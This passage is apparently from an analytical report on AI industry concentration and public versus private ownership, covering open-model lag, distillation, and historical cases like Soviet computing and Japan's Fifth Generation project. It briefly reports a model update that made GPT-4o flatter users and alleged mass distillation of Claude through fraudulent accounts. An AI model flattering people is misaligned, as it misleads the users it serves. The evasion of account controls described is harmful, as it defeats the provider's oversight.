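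Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They suggest that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and answering its users' questions costs perhaps $5 billion. On those figures, one company could serve all the users for $6 billion, while two would need $7 billion between them, only 17 per cent more.

That calculation leaves out most of what a frontier developer spends before it has anything to sell. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025 and about $8 billion on computing to serve its users, according to Epoch AI. If research counts as a fixed cost, one company could do this work for $27 billion, but two would need $46 billion, or 70 per cent more, because each would pay for its own research. The pressure towards concentration at the frontier is therefore much greater than in Goldstein and Salib's calculation.

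A company content to follow the leaders can avoid much of this expense. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, excluding DeepSeek's earlier research. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Followers limit how long a leader can charge high prices for any one model. But they do not pay for the next advance, so a market full of followers could still depend on a few companies to develop more capable models.

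User data may also concentrate AI development, because a popular product collects more of it, which improves the model and attracts more users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made this argument in 2022, before reasoning models existed. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where well-designed tasks matter more than records of what users typed. Training on users' approval can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter people. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could become important again if models have to learn practical jobs by guiding people through them.

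But users also bring in money, which Goldstein and Salib say little about. Anthropic's revenue let it rent more chips in 2026, and it can use them to build a better model and earn more revenue. Better models can also speed up a company's own research, as METR found at Anthropic. Both feedback loops favour the leading company, and neither depends on user data.

A shortage of chips strengthens the first of these loops. TSMC's most advanced production lines were full in mid-2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. When there aren't enough chips, they go to companies that can pay in advance and sign long contracts. Hyperscalers, the largest buyers, also pay about 5 to 10 per cent less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI uses.

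Goldstein and Salib make a good case that no developer has an unassailable lead. Falling prices also support this. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens, but only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. However, Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to general-purpose models and agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. They also set aside the effects of one company operating at several stages, which is half of Korinek and Vipra's concern. Developers could keep competing intensely on models while most of the profit goes to whoever controls the chips.

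### Bottlenecks and owners

ASML is the best example in AI of a firm that others could not quickly replace. An industry analyst told Sterling and Vifflin that chip makers plan their factories around the tools they expect ASML to sell five to seven years later. Experts expect its dominance in advanced chips to last for years despite Chinese and American efforts to catch up. If ASML closed, progress in chips would suffer badly, which would hurt AI too. The claim that AI progress depends on a particular firm is therefore much stronger for ASML than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

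ASML could change owners without being replaced. If a government or a pension fund for its workers bought all the shares, the company would still have its engineers, suppliers and designs. The new owners might later invest less or appoint worse managers, but that would depend on their incentives, which can't be inferred from ASML's market share.

Somebody with enough money and a reason to spend it can also overcome a bottleneck. Google designed its own chips, called TPUs, even though Nvidia's position in chip design once looked nearly as secure as ASML's. TPUs now provide almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. This supports the investment claim but doesn't settle the private-ownership claim. TSMC still manufactures Nvidia's chips, and Google still depends on ASML's machines.

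Developers outside the United States can evidently get close to the frontier with far less hardware than the five hyperscalers own. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, but Chinese organisations helped build 30 of that year's 95 notable models. The ownership figure leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents over two years. Even with the highest estimate of smuggling, China's share would be only about 13 per cent. Many notable models are well short of the frontier, but the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

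Governments have also started to enter the market. Nvidia attributes 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue, roughly $30 billion, to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects to strengthen a country's own AI capacity. National governments usually promote these projects, but companies own most of the hardware. The projects show that governments can direct large sums towards chips, but they reveal much less about how well a government would use those chips to build a model.

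Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run developer would do especially well, because private investors are already putting a lot of money into AI and every developer is competing for the same few researchers. That is a sensible objection to adding a public laboratory to today's market, but it is weaker if public money replaces private money. If private developers cut back, their researchers would be looking for work and their chips would be cheaper to rent.

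## How quickly rivals reproduce an advance

In early 2026, three companies released almost equally capable models within eight weeks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February and scored 156.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March with 156.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April with 156.2, according to Epoch AI. Users also rate the leading models almost equally. On a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, Stanford HAI found Anthropic 22 points ahead of OpenAI in March 2026, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of the votes.

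This is hard to reconcile with the firm claim, though it isn't surprising that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep pace with one another, since all three have enormous amounts of compute. How soon developers of open-weight models catch up is a harder test, because most of them have far less. Most are also private companies, so their speed is little evidence for or against the private-ownership claim.

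### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares releases from May 2024 to December 2026 to measure how far open models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. It finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model and counts the days between the two releases. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

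The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. It keeps growing until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and the lag from that date was only 52 days. But Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

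This method can measure a lag only after it has ended. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's scale and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody knows yet how long an open model will take to reach 368. If it takes a year, the 93-day figure will have been a poor guide to how replaceable Anthropic was in December 2026.

Small errors in a score can also change the lag by months, because the best closed score rises in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. That puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. If it had scored two points lower, it would have been below GPT-5 too, and so more than eight months behind. Epoch AI's margin of error is larger than two points.

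### One model, two to eight months behind

Averages smooth out some of this variation. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated the four-month average lag from Epoch AI's index for January to May 2026. But the estimated lag depends more on which tests are used than on how the average is calculated, as the estimates for a single model show.

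DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, compares models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills and gives separate results for short tasks and for long attacks on a simulated company network. AISI's American equivalent, CAISI (2026), ran nine benchmarks in five fields and also calculated what DeepSeek's own figures implied.

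| Who chose the tests | V4 Pro's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

V4 Pro did best on tests with public questions. On one set of competition mathematics problems it scored 97 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 92. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. A developer can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or adjust its model until its scores on well-known tests improve. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

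Other comparisons fit this explanation. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved 60 per cent of its index to private questions or hidden answers and gave more weight to long practical tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

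Some biases make open models look worse than they are. To keep test questions private, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may not run them as well as the developer's would. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested.

Open developers were probably about four months behind on general ability in 2026, and about six to ten months behind on unfamiliar or long tasks. The lag in hacking falls in between. AISI's overall estimate is four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a later open model, GLM-5.3.

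The evidence on whether the lag is growing is mixed. On hacking, it shrank from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. The average lag measured by Epoch AI rose from three months to four. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Moonshot's July 2026 model was six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If the whole frontier had sped up that much, a four-month lag would represent about as much improvement as a lag of seven and a half months did before.

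The leaders also do some things that followers can't yet do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models ran code of their choosing through an average of 20 of these flaws, while Kimi K3 did so through none. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed developers keep making new kinds of valuable work possible.

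### The models that followed GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. It described the model's design, its size and the mixture of text in its training data, but OpenAI kept the weights. Other companies took about a year or more to publish language models of similar size:

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Published | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, China | 200 | April 2021 | 11 |
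| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 | August 2021 | 14 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | 280 | December 2021 | 18 |
| OPT-175B | Meta, US | 175 | May 2022 | 23 |

Size is only a rough guide to ability. Huawei trained its largest model on much less text than OpenAI had used, so it did not match GPT-3, whereas Gopher beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta's OPT-175B was roughly as good as GPT-3, and Meta shared the weights with researchers on request. But by then the frontier had advanced, and SemiAnalysis considers Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, the first open model to come near it.

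These followers had little opportunity for distillation, because OpenAI at first let people use GPT-3 only through a service with a waiting list, and Huawei and Naver were building models for Chinese and Korean. They had the published recipe and knew that it worked. Companies in five countries could therefore do roughly what OpenAI had done, which is strong evidence that OpenAI wasn't the only company with the skill.

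### DeepSeek-R1 after OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, and OpenAI reported that it got better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't explain the training method in any detail. It also showed users only a summary of the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

DeepSeek already had some of the parts. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and used it to train a small mathematics model. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates an advantage for each answer:

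advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more probable and the steps in the wrong answers less probable. As in other reinforcement learning, the model has to get some answers right to begin with.

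By December 2024 DeepSeek had a capable enough model in V3. It trained V3's base model with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, using no worked examples of reasoning and rewarding only correct answers and a required layout. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent on a competition mathematics test and learned to write longer solutions and check its own work, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 examples, most of which its own models had written, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

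DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the mathematics test, against 79.2 for the full version of o1, and did slightly worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. By yaroslavvb's measure, V3 had been almost ten months behind the best closed models, so the new method let DeepSeek close about half of that gap within weeks.

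OpenAI was clearly not the only company that could make a reasoning model. Google released one in December 2024, and Moonshot published a broadly similar method in the same week as R1. But all these models came out after o1, which DeepSeek's paper credits with being first to show the benefit of longer reasoning.

Developers reproduced o1 about three times as fast as they had matched GPT-3's size. In 2020, a company that wanted to follow OpenAI had to find the money and build a team for a kind of project it had never tried. By 2024, rivals already had the chips, the staff and a large model they could retrain cheaply.

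### What followers get from the leader

AI developers don't work in isolation, and a follower can gain from a leader in several ways. A short lag is therefore weaker evidence that progress didn't need the leader than it would be if followers worked alone, like the wartime physicists who independently found the four-factor formula.

One way rivals catch up is by learning that something works. Suppose five research directions look equally promising, only one pays off, and testing each at full scale costs $200 million. A leader who tries them in random order will test three on average, for $600 million. A follower who has seen the leader's product may be able to tell which direction to pick and spend only $200 million. The follower can also raise that money more easily, since investors can see the product too.

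Followers can also read published methods. After January 2025, American developers could study DeepSeek's recipe, just as DeepSeek had studied the transformer. Developer effects differ little between the leading companies, as one would expect if good methods spread quickly.

Distillation is the most disputed of these advantages, and it can be powerful. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent on the mathematics test. The same model scored 72.6 per cent when trained on R1's answers instead, which took much less compute.

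OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which its terms of use forbid. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper later that year, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although V3's training text came from the web and included pages those models had written. This is more believable because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected it just by asking for it. DeepSeek could still have used o1's final answers.

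In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation: that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share might have been useful late in training, since R1's main fine-tuning set had 800,000 examples, but it could not have replaced the trillions of tokens needed to train V3.

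In thezvi's view, distillation from Claude is "clearly part of the story" of Kimi K3 but nowhere near all of it. Moonshot emphasises other causes. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot says design changes made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute and data into capability. The model's size probably explains a good deal of its capability.

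The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. The public versions of leading American models have safeguards against hacking, so a rival would struggle to collect good examples to train on. If that is right, Moonshot's lag on hacking better reflects what it can do on its own than its shorter lag on general tests, where it could learn more from the leading models' outputs.

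Followers have these advantages only because another company is ahead. Suppose a follower matches a leader's model after four months. Without the leader, the follower would probably have taken longer, because it would have had to find the right direction and write its own examples. The measured lag is therefore roughly a minimum for how much the leader sped things up, though not a strict one, since the leader also uses chips and researchers that would otherwise be available to others. A short lag shows that many companies can follow, but it is much weaker evidence that the frontier would have advanced as quickly without a leader.

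### Whether OpenAI brought scaling forward

The most important case is OpenAI's bet on scale. Barnett and colleagues would expect somebody else to have made the same bet soon afterwards if OpenAI had not. Drago thinks choices like the founding of OpenAI brought general AI decades closer. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), also regards the bet as a choice and argues that OpenAI's example pushed the industry away from methods that need less data and computing power.

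There is good evidence that others were moving the same way. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published regular scaling patterns for language, speech and image models in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. Google described a translation system with 600 billion parameters only a month after GPT-3 appeared, too soon for it to have been a response. (It used a small part of the network for each word, so it was much cheaper to train than its size suggests.)

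The sizes of earlier language models allow a rough estimate of when a rival would have matched GPT-3's size. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion a year later, an 11-fold increase. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of Turing-NLG. If other companies had continued at the same rate, one of them would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, eight or nine months after OpenAI did.

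That estimate is probably too optimistic. Companies that could read OpenAI's paper took 11 months to publish a model of the same size, and 14 to publish one in English. Without the paper, they would presumably have taken longer. The estimate also extrapolates from growth that GPT-2 had encouraged. Google had far more money and computing power than OpenAI throughout, so resources alone don't explain why OpenAI went first. OpenAI's leaders were unusually confident that scaling up models would work.

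When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google already had a capable chatbot, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude that it had decided not to release. ChatGPT's success therefore mainly changed how soon the public saw such systems and how much investors would pay for the next ones. But Claude is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and some of them had led the work on GPT-3.

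This evidence fits a delay of one to three years better than almost no delay or a delay of several decades. The upper end allows for the possibility that a slower start would also have reduced later investment, an effect nobody has measured.

### When a small budget catches up

A developer that can't match the leaders' spending might still catch up eventually, because chips get cheaper and methods improve for everyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026 workshop paper) models a race between a developer with a fixed budget and a leader whose spending grows exponentially. In this model, the outcome depends on the metric used.

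Let m be the yearly gain in effective compute from better chips and methods, which both developers enjoy, and s the yearly growth in the leader's spending. Both start with effective compute C₀. If a model's removable error is A × C⁻ᵃ, the gap after t years is

gap = A × (mᵗ × C₀)⁻ᵃ − A × ((s × m)ᵗ × C₀)⁻ᵃ.

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap widens at first and then closes. The length of task that a model can finish behaves differently. One mistake can ruin a task with many steps, so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length that a model can manage at a given reliability.

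For an illustration, suppose that tenfold effective compute halves the error. (Fogelson and colleagues think it takes about 90 times the compute, which would slow everything down without changing the pattern.) The follower's effective compute grows tenfold every two years and the leader's a hundredfold:

| Year | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap (points) | Follower's task length | Leader's task length |
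|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 1% | 0.13% | 0.9 | 8 hours | 64 hours |

Users will soon find little difference between the leader's model and a rival's for short tasks that a person checks, but they will find the leader's model further ahead every year when they want to hand over a week's work.

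Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a ceiling whose growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. That is extremely slow, since squaring the compute adds only a fixed amount to log(log C). Chess shows both outcomes. An ordinary phone can now beat any human player, so a bigger computer is no more useful for beating humans, but it can still beat the phone.

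Fogelson and colleagues assume in their model that efficiency gains are shared. They acknowledge that leading companies may keep some methods and data to themselves, which would slow the follower down. But they argue that as long as some gains reach everyone, the follower still catches up in the long run on measures with a ceiling.

A more serious problem for the question of ownership is that m stays the same however much the leader spends. In reality, large developers fund many of the experiments that lead to better methods, and their chip orders help fund the development of better chips. If the leaders stopped spending and m fell from about 3.2 a year to 1.5, the follower would need almost six years instead of two for each tenfold gain in effective compute.

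## Historical cases under other economic systems

No centrally planned economy has built a large language model, since the Soviet Union broke up decades before the necessary chips existed. Evidence about AI under other economic systems therefore has to come from other technologies, and from countries that differed from today's United States in much more than the ownership of industry.

### Kornai's list of new products

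The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who worked under both systems, assembled the best-known evidence in capitalism's favour. He listed products from about 1920 onwards that he thought had changed daily life, and recorded which company and country first brought each one to market, and in what year. The list includes the tea bag, instant coffee, the microwave oven and the main inventions in computing. Kornai concluded in *Innovation and Dynamism* that capitalist countries introduced every revolutionary civilian product, while socialist countries at most developed new military ones.

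Kornai attributed this to how each system treats a person with an unproven idea. Under capitalism, an inventor can try one investor after another, and somebody may take the gamble because success can make a fortune. Companies also have to worry about rivals with better products. In a planned economy, an inventor needed approval from superiors who stood to gain little if the idea worked, and the plan had already assigned the money and materials elsewhere. Shortages made this worse, because factories had no need to improve products that customers were already queuing to buy.

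One of Kornai's examples is Marcell Jánosi, an engineer in Budapest who designed a small floppy disk in a hard case in the early 1970s. His superiors never put it into large-scale production and let the patent lapse.

Patent records support part of this explanation. The Soviet state owned most inventions and gave each inventor a certificate and a payment based on how much money the invention saved. Fadeev, Lerner and Moscona (2025), in *Constructing the Soviet Patent Dataset*, found that the Soviet Union produced fewer certificates than the United States did patents, but made large gains from the early 1960s through the 1980s. Soviet engineers were evidently inventing a great deal, but factories were slower to use the results. Martens (1991) found that the United States and West Germany put half of their inventions to use in little more than a year, while the Soviet Union needed well over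 two. The payment scheme may also have steered inventors towards cheaper ways of making existing products, because a completely new product has no earlier cost to compare with.

One advantage of the certificates over patents was that they gave nobody the right to stop others from using an invention. Lebedenko (2024), in *Open innovation under authoritarianism*, argues that Soviet law created an open and highly coordinated system of innovation within the country's borders, and that this made rapid industrialisation possible. This is compatible with Kornai's findings, because much of Soviet industrialisation consisted of spreading methods that already existed elsewhere.

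Kornai's choice of products favours capitalism. Soviet planners gave consumer goods such as toasters much lower priority than rockets, and Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into orbit in 1961. They also had civilian firsts outside consumer goods, such as the tokamak, a machine that confines extremely hot plasma with magnetic fields. ITER, the international fusion project in France, uses the same design, according to TheCollector's *8 Innovations From the Soviet Union*. Fadeev and colleagues calculate that 491,617 Soviet and Russian certificates are still secret, so outsiders cannot properly judge the military inventions.

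Wealth matters too. American households could afford the first microwave ovens, and Soviet households mostly could not. Few poor capitalist countries appear on Kornai's list either. East and West Germany are a fairer comparison because they started with similar industries and skills. In 1988, East Germany presented a one-megabit memory chip, after a microelectronics programme that cost around 14 billion marks. Japanese companies had already been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany never managed to mass-produce them. But Western governments restricted the sale of advanced equipment to the Eastern bloc, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership.

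Kornai also credited each product to the company that first sold it, which leaves out any public money spent earlier. Raytheon, for example, developed the microwave oven from its wartime work on military radar. His list is good evidence of who brings new products to market, but much weaker evidence of who pays for the science behind them.

Kornai's argument was about deciding whether to let somebody try an idea that will probably fail. Weekly Worker's *Socialism, shortages and surrender* rejects his case partly on the ground that modern computers make economic planning feasible, but a planner who can calculate how much steel to produce still has to decide this.

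His evidence applies more to some parts of AI than to others. Planned economies did badly at the kind of work involved in finding thousands of uses for a language model, because it needs many people to try things without permission. Training a larger version of a model that already works is closer to a rocket programme, which has a known goal and a very high cost.

### Soviet computers

Soviet computing began well under full state ownership. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev had one of the first electronic computers in continental Europe working by 1951. His later BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, performed about a million operations a second. The computer pioneer Boris Malinovsky, quoted in Wikipedia's *BESM-6*, judged that it could compete with the best machines in the world, and said that Soviet scientists finished processing the data from the joint Apollo–Soyuz mission half an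 hour before the Americans. But that was only one task, and the American CDC 6600, released four years before the BESM-6, was roughly three times as fast. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) concludes that home-grown Soviet designs came close to the Western state of the art but could not get beyond it.

The larger problem was making enough computers that could work together. A byte, the small group of binary digits a computer handles as a unit, had six digits on the BESM-6 and seven on the Minsk series, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, used eight. Its machines were compatible, so a customer could buy a bigger one and keep the old programs.

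By 1967 the Soviet leadership accepted that its efforts to speed up computer production had failed and that the gap with the West was growing. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, used declassified archives to trace the response. Departments proposed different solutions, and the government decided to borrow American designs, ignoring other options from leading scientists. Bodrova and Kalinov blame departments' pursuit of their own interests and a failure to see how important computers would be.

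The result was Ryad, a series of machines modelled on the System/360. Five Eastern European countries joined the project in 1969. According to the CIA, the final decision to follow IBM was apparently made the same year. The planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers running by 1980. *RYAD*, an online account of the project, says that the Eastern bloc installed more than 15,000, that few were fully compatible with IBM's products, and that they had a reputation for breaking down. The machines were also years late in offering features such as timesharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. IBM had already released the System/360's successor when the first Ryad machines reached customers in the early 1970s.

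Private companies copied IBM too. Kuzminskiy points out that Amdahl, an American company, built machines that ran IBM's programs, and that Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi later obtained licences for IBM's operating system. The Soviet Union had tried to get a licence in 1967 and failed. The private companies did well from copying because they could buy or make excellent components, whereas Soviet engineers had to work out much of IBM's design and then build it with parts that were years behind.

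A shortage of components explains much of Ryad's poor quality, and the Western embargo caused part of that shortage. Rivalry between departments helps explain why the Soviet Union had so many incompatible machines. State ownership probably contributed by weakening incentives, since a factory that met its production target suffered little if its computers broke down.

State ownership can't be the whole explanation, because the same state did much better in industries it prioritized. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a Cold War study of technology exports, found that Soviet industry learned well from foreign technology in high-priority sectors, notably the military, and poorly in the sectors that imported most of it. A government that gave frontier AI the priority Soviet leaders gave missiles would probably do better than the makers of Ryad did. But Soviet leaders could not give every industry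 that priority, and civilian computing did not receive it.

### Glushkov's network and Chile's Cybersyn

The Soviet Union also tried to build a national computer network. Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, wanted to link factories and planners across the economy so that computers could speed up decisions about what to produce. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, would have had a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones. He estimated that it would cost at least 20 billion roubles over 15 years.

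On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the small committee that governed the country. General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and Premier Alexei Kosygin had promised their backing, according to New East Digital Archive, but neither attended. The finance minister refused to support the plan. The History of Computing (2020) mentions worries about which ministry would control the network. The Politburo settled for a weaker programme under which factories and ministries kept building separate systems.

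Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames infighting between institutions for the Soviet Union's failure to build a national civilian computer network. He rejects technological backwardness as the reason, because the Soviet military had working networks. By contrast, the American government paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and researchers at different institutions cooperated to build it. Peters writes in the introduction to his book, reprinted in part in e-flux Conversations' *How Not to Network a Nation*, that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". He tells Hutchings in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the planned economy was a hierarchy only in principle, and that informal relationships and competing authorities ran it in practice.

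The contrast with ARPANET is a little too simple. Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* questions whether Soviet institutional culture was the main reason for the failure. ARPANET linked just four computers at the end of 1969, whereas Glushkov asked for a system to manage an entire economy. Few governments of any kind would have approved a project that large in one meeting. Smaller projects made more progress, and Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* notes that local centres and industries gained some immediate benefit from computer models.

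The immediate cause of the refusal was rivalry between ministries, not a lack of components. Central control of investment made the refusal final because it left Glushkov no other funder to approach, whereas American researchers could apply to several public agencies. Benanav's single board per sector has the same weakness as the Soviet system.

Fear of the Soviet plans had more effect abroad than the plans themselves had in the Soviet Union. Gerovitch (2008) cites a 1962 memo in which an aide to President Kennedy warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". Governments can evidently fund technology in response to a rival's announced plans, whether or not the rival carries them out.

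Chile's Cybersyn was a smaller attempt to manage nationalised industry by computer, between 1971 and 1973. Munn and Magee (2024), in *Other Worlds*, describe its four parts: a network of 500 telex machines for sending figures from factories, software to analyse the figures, an economic simulator and a control room. President Salvador Allende's government had completed only part of the system when a military coup overthrew him. The project was too brief and incomplete to judge what public ownership could have done with it.

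### Public money behind AI

Governments in capitalist countries paid for much of the research that today's AI companies use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that the idea of AI came from the private sector but that the field's growth depended largely on public investment. Most of the American government's funding came from the Defense Department, especially its research agency, DARPA. Everett's *A Protean Technology*, a history of DARPA that the agency commissioned, dates its support for AI to 1963, when programme manager J.C.R. Licklider funded a project on machine-aided cognition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

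Governments also funded neural network research. In the late 1950s, the US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort images. In the 1980s, the Navy also supported work on backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a network to reduce its error. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on backpropagation, moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. Canadian public grants helped sustain his research through years when few companies were interested, and his group produced AlexNet in 2012.

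Private companies contributed too. In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs developed neural networks that could read handwritten numbers on cheques. AT&T had been a protected monopoly for most of the laboratory's existence, which fits Schumpeter's view that such firms can afford research. *How Industrial Research Labs Turned the U.S. Into a Tech Superpower* (2026), which summarises a study of 1.6 million patents, traces America's technological lead to the spread of company laboratories in the 1920s. Consumer demand for video games led companies to develop the graphics chips that made AlexNet possible.

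This history is strong evidence that the basic ideas could be developed without an owner who expected to profit from them. But the research was cheap enough in the 1980s that a university group could make real progress with a few workstations, so we can't tell from the record of research grants whether a government would pay billions for a single model.

### The Fifth Generation project

Japan tried something closer to a national AI programme. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute in Tokyo, with engineers on loan from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other companies, to build what it called fifth-generation computers. The government spent more than 50 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on the project over about a decade.

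The project relied on logic programming, in which programmers write down facts and rules, such as "Ken is Yumi's father" and "a father's father is a grandfather", and the computer works out what follows. Real problems need an enormous number of these inferences, so the institute designed special machines with hundreds of processors to carry out many of them at once.

The machines worked, but hardly anybody bought them. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that general-purpose computers could do similar work for less. Researchers had also found that writing out enough rules to cover everyday knowledge was much harder than they had hoped. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

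Private investors backed much the same approach as government officials, and it did not scale. American companies such as Symbolics sold special computers for rule-based AI, and their market collapsed in 1987. The failure therefore does not prove that officials are especially bad at choosing technologies.

The market turned against the idea about five years before the Japanese project ended. This is a real advantage of having many separate investors, but it can become a weakness when the idea is good. An investor in 1995 who judged neural networks by their sales would have abandoned them, while public grants kept some researchers working on them until computers were fast enough.

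Partly in response to the Japanese project, DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. In this case, the pressure from rivals that Dafoe describes operated between governments.

### How Taiwan founded TSMC

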